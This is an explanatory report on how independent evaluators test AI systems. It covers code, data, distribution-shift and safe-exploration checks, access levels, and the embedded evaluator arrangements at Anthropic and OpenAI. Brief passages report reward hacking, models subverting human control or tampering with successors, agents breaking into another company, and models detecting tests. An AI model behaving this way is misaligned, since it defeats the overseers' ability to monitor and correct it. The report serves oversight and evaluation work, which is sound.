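# What independent AI safety evaluators should test: code, training data, distribution shift and safe exploration

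## Independent evaluators and the four things they might check

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI system it neither built nor sells. The system's developer is the company or laboratory that built and trained it. Some evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR, and others are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute. An evaluator could check four technical things: whether the system's code works as intended, whether its training data is sound, whether the system still works well on inputs unlike that data, and whether it avoids serious harm while it tries things out or has no clear next step.

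*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between several terms for this kind of work that are often used interchangeably. Verification confirms one specific claim, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. Evaluation measures or describes the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers either activity or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment that assures outsiders that stated information is accurate or that a company meets a standard. The four checks are mostly evaluation but include some verification, such as checking a developer's claim that it removed the test questions from the training data.

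### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

Developers test their own systems, often at length, and know them better than any outsider does, but Brundage and colleagues see two weaknesses in relying on those tests. First, people who work closely together tend to share assumptions and keep their doubts to themselves, so they overlook failures an outsider might look for. Second, the company that decides whether a system is safe enough to release also falls behind competitors if it waits. An approaching launch date can put pressure on its safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early. In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". OpenAI concedes part of this in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem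 with external testing* (2025), which lists protection against "self-confirmation" among the company's reasons for inviting outsiders in.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that developers show their material to evaluators, who would then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It gives the usual reason for not publishing everything and letting the public judge, which is that some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

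Outside testing does find safety problems. Brundage and colleagues point to the British and American government institutes, whose staff tested models before release and identified problems that the developers then addressed. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning, blaming them partly on too much self-certification.

Independence comes in degrees, though. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to companies, which comes close to selling what it evaluates. METR takes no payment from AI companies, yet it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms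 with them. These ties do not justify leaving evaluation to developers alone. Critics of self-assessment do not want developers to stop testing either, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, likewise describes outside assessments as a complement to internal safety processes, not a replacement.

### A cleaning robot, and the words needed to describe it

The four checks are easier to follow with one example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates its argument with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office using ordinary tools. Suppose a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, steers this robot. A camera and image software produce a short description of the room. The language model receives this description and the instruction to clean, then proposes a next step, such as "mop the area by the window".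 The motors carry out the step, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats.

Programmers didn't write out rules for most of this. The robot depends on machine learning, in which computers learn patterns and form associations based on data, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Training adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. The resulting numbers, together with the code that runs them, are the model. An agent is a system that acts rather than only answering, so the robot as a whole is an agent. Its policy is the rule, usually learned, that it uses to choose its next action.

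Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts, and a grader (a piece of code or another model) gives the result a numerical score called the reward. Training then shifts the agent's policy so that actions with high rewards become more likely. If the task is cleaning, the designer specifies only how to score the result, and the agent has to learn how to clean.

Aircraft engineers can validate a control system and show that its chance of failure is extremely low. CSET points out that nobody yet has a comparable guarantee for modern machine learning. An evaluator who wants to know whether the robot is safe has to look for ways it fails.

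### The four checks

In the code check, an evaluator tests whether the programs in and around the system do what their programmers intended. These programs include the code that trains the model, the grader, and the software that turns a proposed step into movement. Suppose the robot's reward should be the amount of dirt before a step minus the amount after it, but a programmer swaps the two terms. Training runs without an error message and the reward rises, but the robot learns to spread dirt. The check comes from ordinary software engineering, which had test methods long before they were applied to learned systems. A 2022 specification on the quality of AI systems from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, refers readers to a general series on software testing for details, according to its entry at the AI Standards Hub. A draft ISO/IEC document lists difficulties that AI adds,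 including outputs that differ from one run to the next, changing environments, and models that keep evolving after deployment.

For the data check, evaluators ask whether the model's training examples are labelled correctly, whether important cases are missing, where the examples came from, and whether somebody could have tampered with them. The robot's image software learned to recognise floors from labelled photographs, and a careless contractor marked oiled wood as vinyl. The robot therefore floods a wooden floor, even though every line of code is correct. A test set from the same contractor would not reveal the problem, because it would contain the same wrong labels. The older discipline here is data engineering, the work of collecting, storing and tracing data. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency includes such work in its technical standard for government AI. The standard requires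 a plan for archiving and destroying data but only recommends mapping the data supply chain and ensuring traceability, which would be more useful to an evaluator trying to find the source of a bad label.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a system's training data and the inputs it receives in use. Amodei and colleagues want a system to often perform well on the new inputs, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. In their example, the strategies a robot learned for cleaning offices might be dangerous on a factory floor, and harsh cleaning materials that suit a factory could do a lot of damage in an office. *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Sodhani, 2018) adds the case of an employee who brings in a small plant, which the robot has never seen before and throws out as rubbish. Misplaced confidence makes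 such errors worse because nothing prompts a person to check. For example, a speech recogniser trained only on clean recordings does badly on noisy speech but often still reports high confidence.

Safe exploration means trying unfamiliar actions in order to learn, without causing serious or irreversible harm. An agent that learns by trial and error has to take some actions that do not look best at the time, or it will never find better ones. Amodei and colleagues want a cleaning robot to experiment with mopping strategies but never to put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. In Sodhani's milder example, the robot tries a wire brush on a stain and ruins the floor. If a language model controls the robot, the same danger can arise after training. In an unfamiliar room, the model may rate "mop along the wall" and "stop and ask" as about equally good next steps, and the wall may have a socket at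 ankle height. Evaluators therefore have to check how a system behaves when it is unsure, as well as while it learns.

### The five problems of 2016

Distribution shift and safe exploration are on the list because of the paper that supplied the robot example. Both topics had their own literature before 2016. Amodei and colleagues, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, grouped them with three other problems under the heading of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour in machine learning systems. Much of the public discussion at the time concerned superintelligent machines, and the group wanted problems that researchers could experiment on straight away. Announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". The group sorted them by the point at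 which the design goes wrong.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The robot's version | Do the four checks cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out something that matters | Knocks over a vase because that is the faster route | No |
| Reward hacking | A trick satisfies the objective | Disables its own vision and so finds no mess | Only where faulty grader code opens the loophole |
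| Scalable oversight | The true objective is too costly to consult often | Must tell lost phones from sweet wrappers without always asking | No |
| Safe exploration | Learning involves risky actions | Puts a wet mop in a socket | Yes |
| Distribution shift | Use differs from training | Cleans a factory as if it were an office | Yes |

Code and data have no separate rows, but the group's definition of an accident includes "implementation errors" in machine learning, and they attribute part of the harm in the last two rows to "insufficient or poorly curated training data". Presumably they saw less need for new research on problems that engineers already had practices for handling.

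The gap in the table matters more, because a robot could pass all four checks and still break the vase. This could happen if its code computes exactly the reward the designer wrote, its data is clean, and the office is familiar, but the designer forgot to account for vases in the reward.

### What evaluators test in 2026

Most outside testing that makes the news is of frontier models, which Brundage and colleagues define as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Evaluators mainly test these models for dangerous capabilities, misaligned behaviour and weak safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, capability tests were the most common, tests of a model's tendencies (to deceive, for example) were becoming more common, and most evaluators could only send questions and read answers.

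A capability test can be as simple as a fixed set of virology questions, or it can be an uplift study, which CSET describes as comparing how people manage a task with and without the model's help. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things. Evaluators in biology and cybersecurity received versions of OpenAI's models with and without safeguards, so they could see what the safeguards were preventing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, is also largely about capabilities.

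More recent work focuses more on misaligned behaviour. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would work inside the company. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the terms narrower than promised. Six people from Apollo Research, which evaluates deceptive behaviour in AI, will spend four months there. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment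 tests, to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will look at alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse models in the middle of training.

The four checks overlap little with capability tests. A model that gives a correct protocol for growing a dangerous virus is worrying because its code works and its data is good. Checking the training data helps only to keep the test valid. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a system may score too high if its training data included the test's contents.

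Safeguards overlap more with the list because many of them are themselves trained models. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that a safety check built on machine learning can fail silently when real inputs differ enough from its training data. Distribution shift is also a problem for evaluators' own tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to get results that generalize much beyond the test settings.

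Investigating misaligned behaviour involves examining code and data, because a faulty grader or bad examples can teach a model to cheat. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors receive source code, training data and evaluation data when an evaluation needs them. The assessors could use these to check the code and the data, but none of the four assignments is a general review of either, and Goodfire's debugging is probably the closest to one.

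Safe exploration has the least obvious counterpart. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo classifies it as loss of control. It is also a case of a system causing harm while still in development, similar to the 2016 group's concern about a robot experimenting with a mop.

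An evaluator who ran all four checks on one system would be unusual. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, found that few existing resources for evaluating AI address both how a system is built and the outcomes it produces. A standard may not settle which methods to use, either. The general AI testing standard that NIST, the American standards agency, has outlined would leave that choice to the testers.

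## What an evaluator must be able to see

An evaluator's access level, meaning how much of a system the developer lets it examine, determines which of the four checks it can run. At the lowest level, someone testing the cleaning robot can type in descriptions of rooms and read the steps the language model proposes. At the highest, they can also read the training code and logs, search the training data and question the engineers.

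### From questions and answers to code and staff

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into how far an evaluator can reach into the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about the model, and how much time the evaluator gets.

An evaluator with black-box access to a model can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. This access can go beyond what a customer gets. Safeguards in the commercial version hide some of the model's abilities, so developers sometimes give evaluators a version that does not refuse requests. Limits on the number of queries can also leave an evaluator with too few answers for a statistically significant result.

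Grey-box access adds some of the numbers inside the model, such as log-probabilities, which record how likely each possible next word was under the model. If the robot's model gave "mop along the wall" only a slightly higher probability than "stop and ask", a grey-box evaluator can see that from a single answer, while a black-box evaluator would have to ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appeared.

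With white-box access, an evaluator can read a model's activations (the values it computes while handling an input) and gradients (how the output would change if a given internal number changed), and can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Apollo Research (2026) wants this access partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

Even white-box access is not enough for all four checks, because a finished model does not contain the program that trained it, and nobody can simply read its training examples back out of it. An evaluator could inspect every number in the robot's model and still not find the line where a programmer swapped the two terms of the reward. Charnock and colleagues count details of the training data as information about the model, along with the developer's own test results and safety measures. Brundage and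 colleagues want auditors to see more than that, including the company's training processes, governance records and allocation of computing power, and to interview staff.

The time evaluators get varies just as much. Some get none before release, while the longest assessments in Charnock and colleagues' scheme last more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That leaves little time to design a test for a particular system, find a flaw in the test and run it again.

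### The least access each check needs

Charnock and colleagues wrote their scheme for tests of dangerous capabilities, and the four checks have different requirements. Safe exploration has two rows in the table because an agent can do harm both while it learns and later, when it is unsure.

| Check | Least access that allows it | What an evaluator can infer with less |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Source code for training, grading and the surrounding software, and permission to run it | That something may be wrong, but not where |
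| Training data | The data, or a trustworthy way to search it, and records of where it came from | That the model probably saw a test question, if it recites one |
| Distribution shift | Questions and answers, with inputs the evaluator chooses | Only what published results and complaints from users suggest |
| Safe exploration during training | Training logs, a description of the training environment, and staff who can explain both | Very little, because the finished model does not show what the agent did on the way |
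| Behaviour when unsure, after training | Questions and answers, preferably in a simulated room | Only what published results and incident reports suggest |

Distribution shift is the easiest of these to test from outside. An evaluator can describe a factory floor to the office robot and see whether it still chooses the gentle detergent. But the evaluator must guess what the model was trained on. If the training data included factories, a good result does not show how the robot would cope somewhere unfamiliar. A written summary of the training data would remove much of the guesswork, and a developer can provide one without handing over the data.

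Tests run from outside a system can raise the suspicion of a fault in its code or training data but cannot confirm it. If a robot spreads dirt, the cause may be a swapped reward, mislabelled photographs or a faulty motor program. Good test results are also only weak evidence that the code and data are sound, because the tests may never trigger a fault that matters only in rare situations.

One way to examine data without taking a copy is to use a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which an evaluator's program can run on the developer's data while neither side sees the other's material. Charnock and colleagues think such tools could give evaluators access to training datasets, but the tools are still inefficient on very large computations, and enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. Without such tools, an evaluator can ask the developer to run a search and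 report the result, but has to trust that the report is accurate.

An evaluator who sees only the final model cannot assess harm that happens during training. In its September case for embedded evaluators, Apollo Research gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to tamper with its successor while the company is still using the first model internally. Whether anyone would notice depends on the company's procedures as much as on the model, so an evaluator would need to know, for instance, whether the monitoring software covers every place the company runs the model.

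### Four levels of assurance

Deeper access should justify more confidence in an audit's result. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess the properties of one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The group wants the developers closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 in the near term. Auditors at AAL-3 would assume even less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

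For the robot, an AAL-1 auditor might read the developer's statement that the grader works and then test the finished robot. At AAL-2, the auditor might read the grader's code and rerun its tests. AAL-4 would require something like proof that the code the auditor reads is the code that trained the robot, which reading the code can't provide.

A longer audit allows deeper work, but its conclusions can still go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

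### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' internal design.

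METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact parts of what they write. METR has similar publication rights. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

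NDTV's list of exclusions does not include source code or training data, so METR can presumably see both wherever Anthropic's risk assessors can. The rule on architecture could still hinder a full code check, because training code normally also specifies the model's design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. It adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

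Until then, METR had worked under much tighter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the internal version of the August report as evidence, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto also lets a company block a critical review without the public learning that it existed.

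### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements base access on what each evaluation needs, so the terms differ between evaluators. The table gives the details, drawn from Transluce's announcement, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and the passages of OpenAI's post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training.

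| Evaluator | What OpenAI opens | Source code and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints, some training records, approved staff | Both, where relevant to the agreed questions |
| METR | Checkpoints, recorded attempts at tasks and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Neither named |
| Transluce | A handful of models with their chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Neither named |
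| Goodfire | Model internals, for monitoring and debugging training runs | Neither named |

Only Apollo's terms explicitly provide the access that the code and data checks need, and Infobae reports that they cover only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. If a programmer had swapped the terms of a reward in a training run outside that agreement, Apollo would have no opportunity to see the error. METR has more freedom within its alignment assessment. It sets its own priorities for the selected run and can change them as it learns more, so it may detect a fault in the grader from the behaviour it rewarded, even without reading the code.

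Outsiders will not see everything these teams find. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. The full version of the report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

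On 14 October, a month before these agreements, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, but it got weaker terms on interviews. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

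### Who pays

Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give METR access and tokens (free use of models) for its unpaid work, according to METR's *Featured Research* page. Transluce's pilot is also unpaid, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI also supplies the computing power for Apollo's tests. All three evaluators therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the developers that supply them.

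Goodfire's independence is harder to assess. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The sums are much larger at Accenture, which has commercial ties to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and impose a waiting period on people who move between a developer and an auditor. They also want standard terms of engagement,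 so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who work on its premises.

### The dispute over how much to open

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that of an employee, and Mowshowitz, who welcomes the pilots, also concludes that they fall short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without prior approval, the team has to involve OpenAI before any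 substantive conversation, which could deter someone who wants to report a problem quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, is at least a starting point for a standard, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions. AEF-1 calls for enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing, but Charnock and colleagues observe that it does not specify which kind of access is necessary when. After a pilot with several companies, METR used its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to call for clearer standards on what developers should disclose to assessors and the public.

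Developers' main argument for limits is that secrets could leak. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets, though one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities alone. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters could learn how to get past them, and attackers could use that knowledge if it leaked. People who review several companies might also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

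Charnock and colleagues nevertheless expect that developers can deal with most of this through ordinary precautions, such as temporary accounts, records of every file an evaluator opens, and reading rooms on the developer's premises. METR's team at Anthropic already works under a similar restriction, which prevents even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects from seeing its work. Apollo Research adds that a third party can inspect sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. This protects the material, but readers must trust the evaluator's judgement because they cannot check the evidence themselves.

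Secrecy is a good reason to redact a model's architecture from a public report, but a weaker one for keeping evaluators from the code that computes a reward, if they have signed confidentiality agreements and work on the developer's machines. Access to internal messages is harder to decide, because they would reveal many secrets unrelated to the evaluators' questions but are also where an engineer might first mention that a reward looks wrong.

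Evaluators also need to keep some of their test questions private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. A developer that saw the questions could train on them, deliberately or by accident. An evaluator who works entirely on the developer's computers may find it hard to hide them.

Wider access would not help much without enough people to use it. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established process, whereas METR has six people who must read a large volume of internal documents while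 designing their own tests. He welcomes the arrangement as a pilot and would judge it by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also raises the concern about resources, and adds the condition that the findings must influence the developer's decisions.

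## Testing code when the right output is unknown

Any learned model comes with a good deal of ordinary code, and an evaluator with access to it would examine five programs. In the cleaning robot, the data pipeline collects the floor photographs, resizes them and attaches their labels. The training loop shows examples to the model and adjusts its parameters. The grader computes the reward, and the serving software runs the finished model on new camera images. The fifth program turns the model's proposed step into commands for the wheels and the mop.

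In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google compare training to compilation, which turns a programmer's text into a program that a computer can run. By their analogy, a learned system is compiled from both code and training data, so both need tests. However, most methods for testing code assume that somebody can recognise a wrong answer.

### The oracle problem

A tester needs an input and a way to judge the output, called a test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues define it in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. A program that squares numbers has a trivial oracle, because anyone can work out that 7 should give 49. The oracle problem arises when the correct output is hard to specify. For example, nobody can write down the correct next step for a cleaning robot in every possible office. If somebody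 could, the developer would program those rules directly instead of training a model.

When no automatic oracle is available, people can still judge outputs one at a time, which Barr and colleagues treat as the last resort. This is slow, and some outputs are hard even for experts to judge. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of checking a malware detection model, where even a security professional has trouble telling whether a program is malicious without running it.

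An automatic oracle can accept incorrect behaviour or reject correct behaviour. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no oracle can be both. For example, "the program did not crash" is a complete oracle for a program that should never crash, but it is far from sound, because it also accepts a robot that spreads dirt without crashing. Most ways around the oracle problem are also unsound. They can expose some wrong outputs without anyone knowing the right one, but they miss others.

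### Unit tests, properties and fuzzing

Much of the robot's code has no oracle problem, because a tester can work out the correct output, such as the reward, on paper. A unit test runs one small piece of code on an input with a known answer. If the dirt goes from 10 grams to 4, the reward should be 6. Code that swaps the two amounts returns −6 and fails the test before any training.

Training loops are harder to test this way because training is slow and nobody knows in advance which numbers it should produce. Breck and colleagues suggest several shortcuts:

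- Generate random data and train for a single step, which exposes many common mistakes in the use of software libraries.
- Train for a few steps and check that the model's error falls.
- Train on a few examples until the model memorises them. If it can't, something is wrong with the learning.
- Interrupt training and check that it can resume from a saved copy.

They advise against comparing a partly trained model with a stored result from an earlier run, because these tests are hard to maintain and give little insight into what went wrong. All four shortcuts check whether the model learns, but a robot with a swapped reward also learns well, so the grader needs its own tests.

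In property-based testing, the tester replaces the single worked example with a rule that must hold for every input, and a program generates thousands of inputs to look for an exception. For the grader, the rule might be that the reward is negative whenever the amount of dirt rises. For the layer that moves the robot, it might be that no command exceeds the top speed, whatever the language model wrote. A badly chosen rule can miss the fault. For example, the rule that an unchanged room earns zero holds for both the correct grader and the swapped one, so thousands of passing tests would not reveal the swap.

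Fuzzing means feeding a program random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. Barr and colleagues call a crash an implicit oracle, because a tester can recognise it as a fault without knowing what the program is for. A fuzzer might send the movement layer an empty instruction, ten thousand characters of nonsense or a distance of minus three metres. This layer is a good target because its instructions come from a language model, which can write almost anything. Fuzzing is less useful for training code, which can keep running after producing an invalid number, such as the result of dividing zero by zero. Breck and colleagues recommend an alarm for such values, which would also give a fuzzer something to detect.

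### Comparing two versions

In differential testing, a tester gives the same input to two programs that should do the same job. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong.

Suppose an engineer rewrites the robot's data pipeline to make it faster. Breck and colleagues would train one model with the old code and another with the new code, then check that the models are identical. This only works if training on the same data always gives the same model, which is often not true of deep learning. Training usually starts from random numbers, and computers working in parallel may process the examples in a different order each time. Engineers can use the same random numbers each time, but the order may still vary.

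Evaluators can similarly compare the code used in training with the code used in deployment. The robot's developer might resize photographs with slow, flexible code during training and with fast code on the robot. If the two programs round differently, the pictures the model receives in the office will differ slightly from those it learned from. Breck and colleagues suggest recording some real inputs and checking that both programs compute exactly the same values from them. They interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that such mismatches had caused problems for many of them, yet this test was among those the teams ran least.

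Pei and colleagues applied differential testing to the learned models themselves. Their tool, DeepXplore, takes several models that do the same task and alters an input until the models disagree. It chooses each alteration by calculating how small changes to the input would shift each model's output, which requires white-box access. The group tested 15 models and found thousands of wrong behaviours, averaging about one a second on an ordinary laptop. One steering model correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

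Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both can make the same mistake. If two image models learned from the same careless contractor's photographs, both will mistake oiled wood for vinyl, and comparing their outputs won't reveal the error.

### A mirrored room

Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, needs only one version of the program. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should, without having to know the right output for either input.

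Suppose the cleaning robot works in a room 6 metres wide. Two numbers give each position: the distance from the left wall and the distance from the near wall. The robot starts at (3, 0), in the middle of the near wall and facing the far one, and there is dirt at (1, 4). The test has four steps:

1. Run the robot and record its path. It drives forward to (3, 4), turns left and reaches the dirt at (1, 4).
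2. Mirror the room by replacing every distance x from the left wall with 6 − x. The dirt moves to (5, 4), and the starting point stays where it was. If the room's description contains the words "left" and "right", swap them.
3. Run the robot in the mirrored room and record the new path.
4. Mirror the new path back and compare it with the original path.

If f(r) is the robot's path in room r, and m is the mirroring, the robot passes when f(m(r)) = m(f(r)).

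Suppose a programmer leaves out the minus sign that distinguishes right turns from left turns, so the robot always turns left. The first run looks perfect because the original room needs a left turn. In the mirrored room, the robot drives to (3, 4), turns left again and ends at (1, 4), four metres from the dirt. Mirroring that path back puts its end at (5, 4) instead of (1, 4), so the test fails and reveals the fault without the tester having to decide what the best path was.

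However, a mismatch isn't always a fault. If a table stands in the middle of the room, the routes around its left and right sides may be equally short, and a robot that always goes left in a tie will fail the test harmlessly. It may be better to compare path lengths and dirt collected than exact routes. The tester also has to hold the language model's randomness fixed or compare averages over many runs.

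The tester also needs to know whether a fault is in the code or in the language model. To find out, the tester can bypass the model and give the movement layer a fixed instruction, then its mirror image. If the mismatch remains, the movement code is wrong. If it disappears, the cause is elsewhere, possibly in a model trained on too few rooms of one layout.

Passing the test does not show that the robot cleans well. A robot that spreads dirt would probably spread it just as badly in the mirrored room. Barr and colleagues therefore classify metamorphic tests as partial oracles.

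### Planting bugs to test the tests

Since each of these methods misses some faults, an evaluator needs to know how well the tests catch bugs before relying on a pass. Mutation testing measures this. The tester makes many copies of a program, plants one bug in each and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the fraction of copies that fail at least one test.

The table shows how this might work with four bugs planted in the cleaning robot.

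| Planted bug | Unit test of the reward | Fuzzing for crashes | Mirrored room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward terms swapped | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Every turn goes left | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Program stops on an empty instruction | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Mop spins at twice the safe speed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The tests catch three of the four bugs, a score of 75%. The tester can also see the need for a property-based test that checks that the mop stays within a speed limit.

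Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, used mutation testing on a learned model that sorts small photographs into ten categories. They created 101 faulty versions of the model with a tool that imitates common developer mistakes. The standard test images exposed 44 of these versions. A second set, made by altering the same images slightly without changing the original model's answers, exposed 46, so each set missed more than half. Some of the missed faults may not matter, because some planted changes have little effect on what a model does. But accuracy on the test images alone would not have shown how many faults those images could miss.

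An evaluator could run the same exercise on a developer's own tests. This can be expensive, because a bug planted in the training code affects the model only after retraining.

### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests, is much easier to measure. Low coverage is a useful warning. One team that Breck and colleagues interviewed found an untested thousand-line file that created its model's inputs. High coverage is less informative because a line can run without any test checking its result.

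Code coverage reveals even less about a learned model. Most modern models are neural networks, made of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result. The same few lines of code do this arithmetic for every input, and what the model has learned is stored in the numerical weights that the code uses. For most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

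They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead:

neuron coverage = neurons with an output above a threshold t / all neurons

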